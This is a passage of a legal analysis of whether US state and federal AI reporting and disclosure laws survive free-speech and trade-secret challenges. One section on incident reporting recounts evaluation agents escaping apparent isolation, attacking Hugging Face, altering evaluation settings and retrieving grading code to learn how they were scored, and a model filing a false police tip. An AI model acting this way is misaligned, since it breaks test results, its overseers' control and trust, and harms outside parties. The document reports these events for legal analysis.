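The state would also need experts to explain why these tests reveal a serious danger, and it would need a reason for exempting any company. The state would do better to drop the revenue threshold from such a law, because the narrow duty would cost little and a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

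Evidence on the last alternative would be the hardest to find. If the state can't show that outsiders act on published results, a judge could conclude that sending the scores to a government agency would protect the public just as well. METR's findings about Anthropic don't supply that evidence. They concern an estimate of research speed rather than a test score, and they don't show that a fuller public report would have led anyone to take precautions.

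## Are incident reports and confidential filings safer than published reports?

A report that goes only to the state is usually easier to defend than one that a company must publish, and a report about a past event is easier to defend than one about future risk. But confidentiality alone doesn't protect a reporting requirement. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to confidential risk assessments in *NetChoice*, and the Supreme Court has struck down a confidential filing requirement.

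### When the government is the only reader

The main authority on regulatory filings is the D.C. Circuit's *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011). Federal law requires investment managers with at least $100 million in securities to report their holdings every quarter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which normally publishes them. Full Value, a hedge fund, bought shares in companies and then pressed for changes in how they were run. It feared that publishing its holdings would drive up the price of shares it wanted, so it asked the SEC for an exemption and for confidential treatment, but did not supply the information the SEC needed to decide.

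The court dismissed the objection to publication as premature, because the SEC might still agree to keep the holdings secret, and the fund could return to court if the SEC refused. It rejected the objection to the confidential filing on the merits. It stressed that the SEC, not the public, was the fund's only audience, and it saw no attempt to manipulate public debate. It compared the filing to a tax return and to evidence in court, and asked only whether the requirement was a rational way to achieve the law's purpose. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that June, according to *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court* (Stride, 2011).

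This ruling helps states with AI laws, since incident reports and assessments of internally used models also go to a government office. It covers written explanations as well as figures, because a manager who wants secrecy has to describe its investment strategy and explain why publication would do harm. But Full Value was asking the SEC for a favour, which a developer reporting an incident is not doing, and the court thought securities regulation involved "a different balance of concerns". The ruling also doesn't bind the federal courts in California, New York or Illinois.

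Some judges have been more dismissive of such claims. *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005) concerned a law that made firms managing drug benefits disclose conflicts of interest to their clients. The controlling First Circuit opinion, which Koh quotes at length in *Stolfi*, called the free speech claim "completely without merit". It said that governments have thousands of similar rules and that subjecting them all to extensive First Amendment analysis would be a mistake.

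### May the state publish what it collects?

*Riley* supports a state that collects information and then publishes it. The Supreme Court would not let North Carolina require fundraisers to include a disclosure in their appeals, but it said the state could generally publish the financial forms they had to file. Donors could then find out what share of past donations had reached charities, and fundraisers would not have to interrupt their appeals to tell them.

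Koh reads that passage as a strong hint that filing requirements don't face strict scrutiny, even when the state publishes the results and the figures embarrass the company. She also cites *American Target Advertising v. Giani* (2000), in which the Tenth Circuit applied an intermediate test to a Utah law requiring fundraising consultants to file information that the state made public. The court upheld the filing rules as a way of fighting fraud.

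However, nobody in *Riley* had challenged the filing requirement, so the Court's remark is less authoritative than a holding. The fundraisers' forms also contained financial facts, so the remark is good support for a state that collects and posts virology scores, but much weaker support for one that makes a developer write an opinion about the chance of an epidemic and posts that. State publication also helps an AI developer less than it helped the fundraisers. A system card on a separate web page doesn't interrupt a sales pitch, so who posts it makes little difference to the developer's other speech.

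### Confidential filings that failed

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a California rule that made charities give the attorney general a tax schedule naming their major donors. The state promised to keep the names confidential, though it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 schedules online. It said it needed the schedules to detect fraud, but it hardly ever used them to start an investigation. The Court held that the rule burdened donors' freedom of association and that California had collected far more information than it needed.

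Koh points out that the case was about association, not compelled speech. The decision doesn't directly threaten incident reports, because they don't identify the supporters of a cause. But it does show that a promise of secrecy can't justify collecting information the state doesn't use. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report a developer submits. That should help California, provided the office has staff who can understand the reports and act on them.

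The D.C. Circuit has also ruled against a required statement in an agency filing. The court's original holding in its conflict minerals case, quoted in *Name and Shame No More* (2014), covered companies' reports to the SEC as well as their websites, and the required phrase implied blame in both places.

| Filing | Who could read it | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Value's request for secrecy | SEC | Holdings, strategy and reasons for secrecy | Upheld |
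| Tax form on cash payments | Tax authority | Names of people who paid in cash | Upheld |
| Utah fundraising forms | Public | Financial facts and some supporting reasons | Upheld |
| Oregon drug price reports | Public, except trade secrets | Figures and reasons for price increases | Upheld |
| California donor schedules | State | Names of a charity's supporters | Struck down |
| California child safety assessments | State | Opinions about harm to children | Blocked |
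| Conflict minerals reports | Public | A phrase written by the government | Struck down |

What the state required filers to disclose predicts these results better than whether the filing was confidential, since two of the successful requirements led to publication and two of the failed ones were confidential. Requirements to report facts about the filer's own business usually survived, even when the filer also had to give reasons, while requirements to give opinions on disputed subjects or to list supporters did not.

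### One incident, step by step

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. One of the events of July 2026 shows how these requirements would apply in practice.

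That month OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents it believed were isolated. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents had also run commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

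The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit the statute well. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the only category that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its own developer. The events of 19 July come closer, because the agents interfered with OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could still dispute almost every part of the definition. It could say that the agents used access they had found and deceived nobody, or that a hacking evaluation was designed to elicit hacking. The state could answer that OpenAI had not designed the test to make agents tamper with the grading. The two sides could also disagree about whether agents that cheat for a better score demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

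Suppose OpenAI had discovered the events on 20 July and accepted that they qualified. Its report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days later. If it had also found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have had until 21 July to tell the police or another suitable authority. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have required the report by 23 July.

California's 15-day period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", and a company and the state could disagree about when discovery occurred. If OpenAI had spent two weeks reading transcripts and decided only on 3 August that the agents had deceived it, it could claim to have until 18 August. The state would say that the period began when the company knew the facts. The state has the better argument, because the statute lets a developer file before finishing its investigation and amend the report when it learns more.

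The report itself could be very short:

| Required item | What OpenAI might write | Fact or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 July 2026 | Fact |
| Statement of what happened | Five agents ran commands on our research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. | Fact |
| Internal use | Yes, we were evaluating the models ourselves. | Fact, if an evaluation counts as "use" |
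| Why the incident qualifies | The agents deceived us to get around our controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. | Judgement |

A company doesn't have to say in any of the four items who was at fault or whether its safeguards were adequate. But a company that writes "the agents got around our controls" has come close to admitting that the controls failed. This is a real legal risk. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that month. A company can't refuse to answer on grounds of self-incrimination, because that privilege protects only individuals. But it could write that it was reporting the event because the state might consider it a critical safety incident, and then give the facts the state might rely on.

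How soon a developer must report an incident depends on when it discovers the incident. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police department called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). SB 53 would not have required a report, because the model deceived the police rather than Anthropic and no injury is known. Even if the event had qualified, the 15-day reporting period would not have started until Anthropic found it.

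### Aircraft, medical devices and stolen data

Accident reporting rules in other industries require less judgement. Aircraft operators in the United States must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately and file a written report within ten days. The duty depends mainly on whether someone died or was seriously injured, or the aircraft was substantially damaged, which an operator can usually establish without explaining what went wrong.

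Medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that their device "may have caused or contributed to". Because of the word "may", a manufacturer can report a suspicion without accepting that its device caused the harm. The FDA's rules also state that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event. SB 53's list of report contents includes no similar disclaimer, but it doesn't stop a developer from adding one.

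Data breach laws differ from incident reporting to a regulator because they usually make a company write directly to the people whose information it lost. California prescribes headings for the letter, such as "What Happened". The letter is still mostly facts: what the thief took, roughly when, and what the customer can do about it.

Judges have mentioned some of these rules as examples of ordinary regulation. In *Rowe*, the First Circuit listed accident reports by common carriers, such as airlines and railways, and Koh cited the device rule, noting that the FDA may publish the information it receives. Neither court was deciding a challenge to those rules, so the remarks are only indirect evidence that the rules are constitutional. The decided cases on tax, securities and fundraising filings are better precedents for an AI law.

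Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident resemble the older rules because they require actual harm. The cause can still be hard to establish. If a patient dies after a model shuts down a hospital's computers, the developer may not know whether the shutdown or the illness caused the death. But doctors and engineers answer questions like that with evidence about a past event. The fourth kind is deception that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." Judging whether deception does so is partly a forecast, so it is closer to the risk assessments that courts distrust.

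That doesn't make the whole duty unconstitutional. Every reporting law requires somebody to decide whether it applies. A taxpayer, for example, has to decide whether a gift counts as income. A developer would have a stronger objection to explaining its decision in writing than to making it. A court that agreed could block the requirement to give reasons and still require the date and the description.

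Incident reports might survive even strict scrutiny, which the Ninth Circuit could apply because an accident inside a laboratory has little to do with a sale. Preventing a second, worse accident is a compelling interest. The state also has few alternatives, since testing a model in August can't reveal what it did on a company's computers in July. SB 53 includes a finding that timely incident reports let the government respond to emerging threats, and Philadelphia's complaint is some evidence that waiting for companies to volunteer the information is too slow. A developer's best reply would be to point to the gap in coverage that left out the Hugging Face attack.

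### The trade secret claim

Companies that object to disclosure often also claim that the state is taking their property. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, so a company can argue that a state that publishes its trade secret must pay for it. The Institute for Law & AI describes xAI's claim against California's training data law in those terms.

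The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide manufacturer objected to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disclosing data it had submitted to register its products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but the result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data, as Koh explains:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the statute promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
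|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing either way | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data | No |

After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms and could have kept its data secret by not selling the pesticide in the United States. Before 1972 it had no promise of secrecy and worked in an industry that the public and the government had long watched closely.

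By contrast, the First Circuit held in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) that a Massachusetts law would take tobacco companies' trade secrets without compensation. The law required the companies to give the state lists of the ingredients in each brand, which the state could publish for the sake of public health. The D.C. Circuit later cited it as a case where companies could reasonably expect secrecy because no earlier regulation had put them on notice that they might have to disclose their secrets. AI developers could use the case because they also built their methods before any state asked about them.

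All three judges sided with Oregon on this point in *Stolfi*. A state agency could publish a drug company's trade secret if the public interest required it, though it had never done so. Koh let PhRMA bring its claim before any secret was published, but then applied the usual test for regulations that reduce the value of property, in which courts consider the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic effect and the character of the government's action. Drug companies worked in a heavily regulated industry, and Oregon had allowed disclosure of trade secrets in the public interest since 1987. Publishing part of a secret might also leave most of its value intact.

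The ruling rejected only the argument that every possible publication would be a taking, so a company could still sue over a particular disclosure. PhRMA (2026) overstates the ruling in its petition to the Supreme Court by reading it to mean that drug manufacturers can never bring a takings claim. But the petition raises a good question, listed as the second issue in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, about whether companies in "highly regulated" industries lack any reasonable expectation of keeping trade secrets. Frontier AI is not yet highly regulated, so even if the Supreme Court agrees with Oregon, a developer could argue that it had more reason than a drug company to expect secrecy. Scherer (2026), in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, reports legal experts' view that the case could affect companies well beyond the drug industry.

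### What redaction changes

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, such as their elicitation methods, from the documents they publish. This largely avoids the takings problem for those documents, because a developer can't easily claim that the state has taken secrets it was allowed to withhold.

A dispute could arise if the attorney general decided that a redaction didn't meet the statutory standard of being "necessary". The company could then bring a takings claim based on a specific secret and a specific threat to it, which would be stronger than a general attack on the law. Such disputes might be common. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, more than four per report. Oregon hadn't published any of the claimed secrets, though its lawyer told the trial court it was "possible" that the pending lawsuit was part of the reason.

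The redaction clause applies only to documents that developers publish, so a developer filing an incident report has to rely on confidentiality instead. *Full Value* suggests that this is enough, since a trade secret keeps its value if its recipient has a duty to protect it. The California Legislature imposed such a duty for internal-use assessments, which only staff with a specific need may see. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that officials may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, though they must consider the risk to trade secrets. A developer can reduce that risk by leaving secrets out of the report. For example, OpenAI could report that agents retrieved its grading code without attaching the code.

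Confidentiality can also create a legal problem for a state that later decides to publish. If California amended SB 53 to publish future incident reports in full, it could cite *Riley* against a speech claim. But if it also published earlier reports, developers that had filed them under the present exemption from public records law could compare themselves to Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. The comparison is imperfect because an exemption from records requests is not quite a promise never to publish. Still, California would be wise to apply the new rule only to new reports.

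### What the public loses

The public loses little from confidential reporting when the purpose is an emergency response. If a model is attacking hospitals, the state needs to know quickly, and publishing the details might help someone repeat the attack. Even then, a victim might not hear about the attack. Private companies aren't among those who may receive a California incident report, so a platform that hadn't noticed a break-in would depend on the developer or an official deciding to warn it.

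Withholding information is a bigger problem when people want to judge whether a developer's claims are true. For example, Anthropic redacted METR's November 2026 assessment, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to build powerful models could increase the danger that the assessment was meant to measure. But the public can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a competitor, and can't repeat the calculation that depended on it.

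Readers of that assessment at least had METR's own conclusion, from people who had seen the evidence and did not work for Anthropic. A confidential filing under SB 53 offers less, because the developer writes the summary, the state doesn't automatically receive the underlying data, and the public sees only anonymised totals once a year. With perhaps a dozen companies covered, a hospital that read that developers had reported three incidents would learn almost nothing about which model to avoid.

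## Would the answer differ in New York, Illinois or under a federal law?

A duty to publish test results would probably survive in every court likely to hear a challenge, but a duty to publish risk judgements might survive in some and fail in others. A company normally sues a state official in a federal court in that official's state. Appeals over New York's RAISE Act would therefore go to the Second Circuit and appeals over Illinois's SB 315 to the Seventh, and neither court has to follow the Ninth Circuit. A company challenging a federal law could choose to sue in Washington, D.C., or in its home district, so a developer based in Texas could take its case to the Fifth Circuit.

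Suppose each court reviewed the same clause. It requires a developer to publish the results and conditions of its virology and cyberattack tests, and then to state whether releasing the model materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

### New York

The Second Circuit's precedents favor New York. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. William H. Sorrell* (2001), which concerned Vermont's labels for lamps containing mercury, the court required only "a rational connection" between the purpose of a commercial disclosure and the means of achieving it. Vermont wanted to inform buyers and reduce pollution, and did not claim to be correcting deception. It did not have to prove how much pollution the labels would prevent, because the judges thought some buyers would probably read them and dispose of their lamps properly. New York could similarly argue that some hospitals and universities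 will take more care with a model if they can see its virology score.

New York would also have an argument against a developer that has never advertised its models as safe. The Second Circuit's *Volokh v. James* (2025) repeats an earlier statement that Zauderer's lenient test covers at least misleading speech and, presumably, "the non-disclosure of information material to the consumer". On that view, a company's silence can justify a disclosure rule even if the company has said nothing misleading.

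The risk judgement is harder to defend. The court limited its mercury ruling to facts, and said that making businesses "espouse particular opinions" would probably raise other issues. *Volokh* suggests how it might handle them. After a gunman killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, New York required social media networks to publish a policy on how they respond to reports of "hateful conduct". Two of the three judges thought the law would pass the Zauderer test if a network could publish whatever policy it had, but would fail even intermediate review if the policy had to adopt the state's definition. They asked New York's highest court which reading was correct, and in June 2026 it read the law narrowly. That probably saves the law, according to Mann and Polster (2026), in *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*.

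*Volokh* is more useful for defending safety framework requirements than any Ninth Circuit opinion. The majority reasoned that a company's policies may be controversial, but "the fact that they are what they are is not". A developer would point out that the neutral version of the social media law prescribed no content, whereas the RAISE Act requires a framework to cover a list of topics. The developer would add that the majority stressed New York couldn't punish a network for departing from its published policy, but the RAISE Act makes departing from a framework a violation.

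The risk judgement in the hypothetical clause also depends on the state's definition of catastrophe. But the definition of "hateful conduct" was a problem partly because it included satire and political campaigning, which the First Amendment protects. A definition based on nerve agents and cyberattacks doesn't have that problem, so the Second Circuit could plausibly uphold a duty that the Ninth would block.

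Two trial court rulings also favour New York. On 26 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed X's challenge to a state law requiring platforms to disclose how they monitor hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech* (2026). The Ninth Circuit had ruled for X on a California law covering much the same subjects. But the dismissal in *X Corp. v. James* doesn't bind other judges, and *Volokh* discussed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning with approval, so X would have a respectable argument on appeal.

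The other ruling rejected a retail association's challenge to a required notice telling customers that a merchant used their personal data to set a price. The retailers relied on the Ninth Circuit's glyphosate decision, but the judge found the notice "necessarily accurate" because only merchants who price that way have to post it (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). A capability score is accurate in the same way, because only a developer whose model scored 70 has to report a 70. The retailers appealed, and in February the privacy group EPIC filed a brief supporting the law (EPIC, 2026).

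The Second Circuit can still strike down disclosure laws. In August 2026 it struck down a New York City law that made delivery services such as DoorDash share customers' email and home addresses. The Washington Legal Foundation, or WLF (2026), which had filed a brief against the law, emphasised the customers' privacy. A capability report normally doesn't contain customers' personal details, so the ruling is a weak precedent for a developer challenging a reporting requirement.

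### Illinois

The Seventh Circuit has decided fewer cases of this kind. The leading one, *Entertainment Software Association v. Rod R. Blagojevich* (2006), concerned an Illinois law that made shops put an "18" sticker on "sexually explicit" video games. Illinois compared the sticker to Vermont's mercury label. The court accepted that states may require factual labels but thought this one "far more opinion-based", because a game's maker might define "sexually explicit" quite differently from the state. It applied strict scrutiny and struck down the requirement.

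The virology score resembles the mercury label, while the risk judgement resembles the sticker. A developer could say that Illinois chose and defined the phrase "catastrophic risk", and that careful people disagree about when a model materially increases that risk. Illinois could reply that the sticker carried the state's verdict on the game, whereas a developer reaches its own verdict and writes it in its own words. That difference is real, but the clause would probably still fail because of the court's objection to a subjective category defined by the state.

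The same case is a bigger problem for SB 315's audit requirement. Illinois had also made shops display signs and brochures about the video game industry's age ratings. The court held that this forced retailers to endorse a private body whose message might conflict with their own. An AI developer has to publish its auditor's opinion, but it chooses the auditor, can publish a rebuttal next to the report, and doesn't have to display the report where customers buy the product. A judge might also see the report as more like audited accounts than a shop sign. Even so, the audit is probably the part of the three state laws most exposed to this precedent.

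Trade groups opposed the audits before the bill passed. Akerman reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. A challenger could use the same point in court to argue that an audit report is opinion rather than fact.

Seventh Circuit precedent would help Illinois argue that a system card is commercial speech. In *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores* (2014), a supermarket chain congratulated the basketball player Michael Jordan on a page in a commemorative magazine, which the publisher had given it in return for stocking the magazine. The page offered nothing for sale, but the court treated it as commercial speech because it promoted the chain's brand. The court also said that commercial and other speech are inseparable only when it is "legally or practically impossible" to separate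 them, according to the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Confirms "Image Advertising" is Commercial Speech*. A developer that chose to mix its scores with its risk judgement therefore couldn't claim full protection for the scores.

A pending case may clarify where the Seventh Circuit draws the line between facts and opinions. In April 2025 a federal judge ruled that Illinois can't require medical professionals to discuss the risks and benefits of abortion to qualify for a liability shield, but can require them to give patients written information about providers on request (Bloomberg Law, *Illinois Conscience Law Abortion Discussion Mandate Struck Down*, 2025). The Seventh Circuit heard the appeal in 2026, and *Illinois law forcing pregnancy centers to give abortion info faces appeals court* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes the judges asking whether the law regulates speech or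 medical care. Abortion is much more divisive than virology testing, so a loss for Illinois wouldn't settle much about AI.

### Federal rules in Washington and Texas

The D.C. Circuit hears many challenges to federal agencies, and its precedents are mixed. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), the full court upheld labels stating where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. It held that the *Zauderer* test can apply to disclosures that serve interests other than preventing deception. Then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, agreed with the result but wrote that the test is "far more stringent than mere rational basis review". He also relied on the long history of country-of-origin labels, and AI reports have no such history.

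A year later, in the conflict minerals case, the court limited Zauderer to advertising and point-of-sale labels. Disclosures made elsewhere get ordinary Central Hudson review, as WLF (2017) explains. Then, in *American Hospital Association v. Azar* (2020), the court applied the lenient test to a rule making hospitals publish the prices they had negotiated with insurers. Hospitals post those prices on a website, as developers do with system cards. A government lawyer defending the virology score would cite the hospital case, and a developer would cite the conflict minerals case. The score could well pass either test. The risk judgement would probably fail, because the judges who thought "not conflict free" implied moral blame would object at least as strongly to making a company say that its product makes mass death more likely.

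Despite its conservative reputation, the Fifth Circuit has given governments a helpful precedent. *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023) concerned a rule that made listed companies explain why they had bought back their own shares. The Chamber argued that the rule compelled companies to speak about a contested business practice. The court applied the Zauderer test and rejected the claim, treating a company's reason for its own decision as factual information.

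If that reasoning extends to AI, a developer in Texas might have to explain why it released a model. "We released it because it scored below our threshold" would be such a reason, but the buyback ruling doesn't really cover forecasts like "The release does not materially increase the risk of catastrophe." Three months later, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Book People v. Wong* (2024). It blocked a Texas law that made booksellers rate books for sexual content, because weighing many factors to reach a rating was not the disclosure of a fact. Judging a model's risk also involves a lot of weighing.

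The table gives the likely results for the same clause.

| Court | Likely test for the results | Would the results survive? | Would the risk judgement survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth (California) | Central Hudson | Probably | Probably not, unless it stays close to what the model can do |
| Second (New York) | Zauderer | Very probably | Uncertain |
| Seventh (Illinois) | Zauderer | Probably | Probably not |
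| D.C. (federal rules) | Zauderer or Central Hudson | Probably | Probably not |
| Fifth (federal rules) | Zauderer | Very probably | Perhaps, if it asks only for the company's reasons |

For test results, the choice of court mostly changes how much evidence the government needs. New York could rely largely on common sense, while California should expect to have to prove that the reports inform someone. For risk judgements, the choice of court could change the outcome of the case.

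### Who could sue, and what would a win do?

A developer that has to publish a report can sue, but a long delay may keep it from getting a preliminary injunction. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* covers xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create nude images of people. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect and almost three months after it became law. The judge refused a preliminary injunction mainly because of that delay and did not discuss the merits of xAI's free speech claim. xAI appealed. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act in March 2026, so a developer that sued in December would have waited about three times as long as xAI did and might have to comply while its case continued.

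A win for one developer would directly protect only that developer. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. If xAI won an order against the RAISE Act, New York could still enforce the law against OpenAI. A class action might protect every developer, but courts usually want a class of several dozen members, and perhaps only a dozen companies exceed the laws' main thresholds. But other developers could rely on a published Second Circuit opinion as precedent.

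A trade association can sue for its members if at least one of them could sue, the case fits the association's purpose, and the court doesn't need each member to take part. The lamp manufacturers challenged Vermont's labels this way. This would suit an AI developer that objects to a law but doesn't want its name on the lawsuit. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechNet and Chamber of Progress all opposed SB 315, so they are plausible plaintiffs. Chamber of Progress calls companies such as Google and Amazon partners, and Illinois might question whether they count as members whom an injunction should protect.

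Associations are better suited to challenging a whole clause than to challenging how it applies to one company. Each developer has its own framework, tests and redactions, so a claim about how the law affects a particular system card would need that developer's evidence. Some litigants seem worried about losing the ability to sue through associations at all. In a Texas appeal over required disclosures, WLF (2026) used part of its August brief to argue that the First Amendment favours letting associations sue.

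If a court found only the risk judgement unconstitutional, the rest of the law would probably survive. The judges in *Volokh* asked whether the legislature would have wanted to keep the valid part, and said that "separate commands, separately lettered" can usually stand alone. The RAISE Act has a severability clause and lists risk assessments separately from their results. Illinois has a general statute that presumes its laws are severable. A court could save the duty to report results by reading "results" to mean only measurements. A federal judge might first ask the state's highest court whether the text allows that, though, as the Second Circuit did in *Volokh*.

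### The executive order and the task force

The Justice Department could also sue, and President Trump has told it to look for cases. Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose or report information "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

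This wording covers only disclosures that would be unconstitutional, not transparency laws in general, and the president can't decide which disclosures are unconstitutional. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law was the only state law the order named and that Commerce's list was due by 11 March.

The Attorney General set up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. The Justice Department's founding memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), directs it to challenge state laws that burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or "are otherwise unlawful". Only the last category would cover compelled-speech claims. The task force can't suspend a state law by itself. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department has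 to refer the law, the Justice Department has to sue, and a judge has to grant an injunction.

In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado. This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). xAI had raised free speech claims, but the department argued that the law violated equal protection by treating some kinds of discrimination as acceptable. Colorado then replaced the law, so no court ruled on either argument. As of 5 December 2026, there was no known federal suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

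The department may have chosen equal protection for practical reasons. A federal statute lets the Attorney General join certain equal protection cases, including those about race or sex, but there is no similar general right to join free speech cases, and the speech rights in a case about system cards belong to the developers. The department would find it easier to argue that state reporting laws burden interstate commerce, although the Second Circuit rejected that argument in the mercury case. Lamp makers said they would have to label every lamp they sold nationwide to sell any in Vermont, and the court replied that this resulted from how they had organised their distribution.

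If the department won, the effect would be wider than if a developer won. Giving the United States complete relief could mean barring the state from enforcing the law against anyone, which *CASA* would allow.

The task force may also influence compelled speech law without suing. Its members include representatives of the Solicitor General's office, and the Supreme Court has asked that office for its views on Oregon's drug price reports. The office has to be careful because it also defends federal disclosure rules. If it argued that states can't make companies explain themselves, it could have more trouble defending the SEC's rules.

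### Would a federal law avoid the problem?

A federal reporting law would have to meet the same First Amendment standard, since the amendment applies directly to Congress and reaches the states only through the Fourteenth Amendment. Congress can override state laws and remove any dispute about interstate commerce, but it can't lower the standard for compelled speech. Courts have already heard compelled-speech challenges to federal rules on conflict minerals, meat labels and share buybacks.

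A federal agency's rule can also fail for reasons unrelated to speech. The SEC won the free speech argument over its buyback disclosure rule but lost the case because it hadn't responded properly to comments or justified the rule's costs and benefits. The Fifth Circuit then set the rule aside for everyone. *CASA* didn't decide whether courts may set aside agency rules that broadly, so one developer might get broader relief against a federal regulation than against a state statute.

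Congress has several proposals before it. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission require developers to disclose where their training data comes from, how they train their models and whether they collect data from users, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. These disclosures would be mostly factual and contain little about danger.

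Three later proposals concern frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how the government would learn about a model:

| Proposal | What it would do | What a developer would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Probably information for the regulator's evaluations |
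| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Presumably evidence that the model is safe enough to approve |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Access for the evaluators, who could see results for themselves |

The last column is partly inference because the regulator would settle many details. None of the proposals was law on 4 December, and none would override stronger state laws. Developers would therefore still have to publish the reports that states require, and could still challenge those requirements. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting its emergency management agency accept compliance with equivalent federal requirements.

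A licensing scheme such as the MONITOR Act's would change the analysis more than a federal reporting duty would. A drug company submits trial results because it wants permission to sell the drug, and courts usually treat that as part of regulating the sale. The *Full Value* decision on secret SEC filings also supports requiring an applicant to give reasons. A regulator that decides whether a model is safe doesn't need the developer to publish an opinion on its safety. It can draw its own conclusion from the virology score, which removes the part of the hypothetical clause that most courts would probably reject.

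But licensing also creates a free speech problem. If releasing a model is expression, a rule that forbids release without approval is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts distrust even more than compelled speech. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer that publishes its model's weights could try to extend that ruling to them, though weights are billions of numbers that no human reads for meaning. The government would answer that it is regulating what the model can do, an argument that is strongest for a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself and weaker for one that only writes text.

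Congress also couldn't avoid First Amendment limits just by calling a reporting duty a licence condition. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court refused to let states reduce people's speech rights just by requiring them to hold a licence. Requiring a developer to give its test results to the regulator as a licence condition would be fairly safe, but requiring it to also publish a statement about the chance of catastrophe would raise nearly the same objections as the state laws do.

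## Which report designs are most likely to survive?

A law is most likely to survive if it makes developers publish the results of tests they have already run, and least likely if it makes them repeat a state-written warning. Governments can also reduce or avoid compulsion by punishing false safety claims, testing models themselves, sending in auditors or asking for reports when they buy AI, but each of these options leaves some information unpublished.

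### Five ways to ask about the same danger

Suppose a legislature wants people to know whether a new model could help someone make a virus. It could write the reporting duty in five ways, listed from most to least likely to survive a compelled speech challenge.

| Rank | Design | What the developer might have to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Results of tests it already ran | "The model answered 70 of 100 questions on our virology test." |
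| 2 | Results of a test the state prescribes | "The model answered 62 of 100 questions on the state's virology test." |
| 3 | Its existing policy | "We tighten security around any model that scores above 85." |
| 4 | A risk judgement | "Releasing this model does not materially increase the chance of an epidemic." |
| 5 | A warning in the state's words | "WARNING: This model may help people make biological weapons." |

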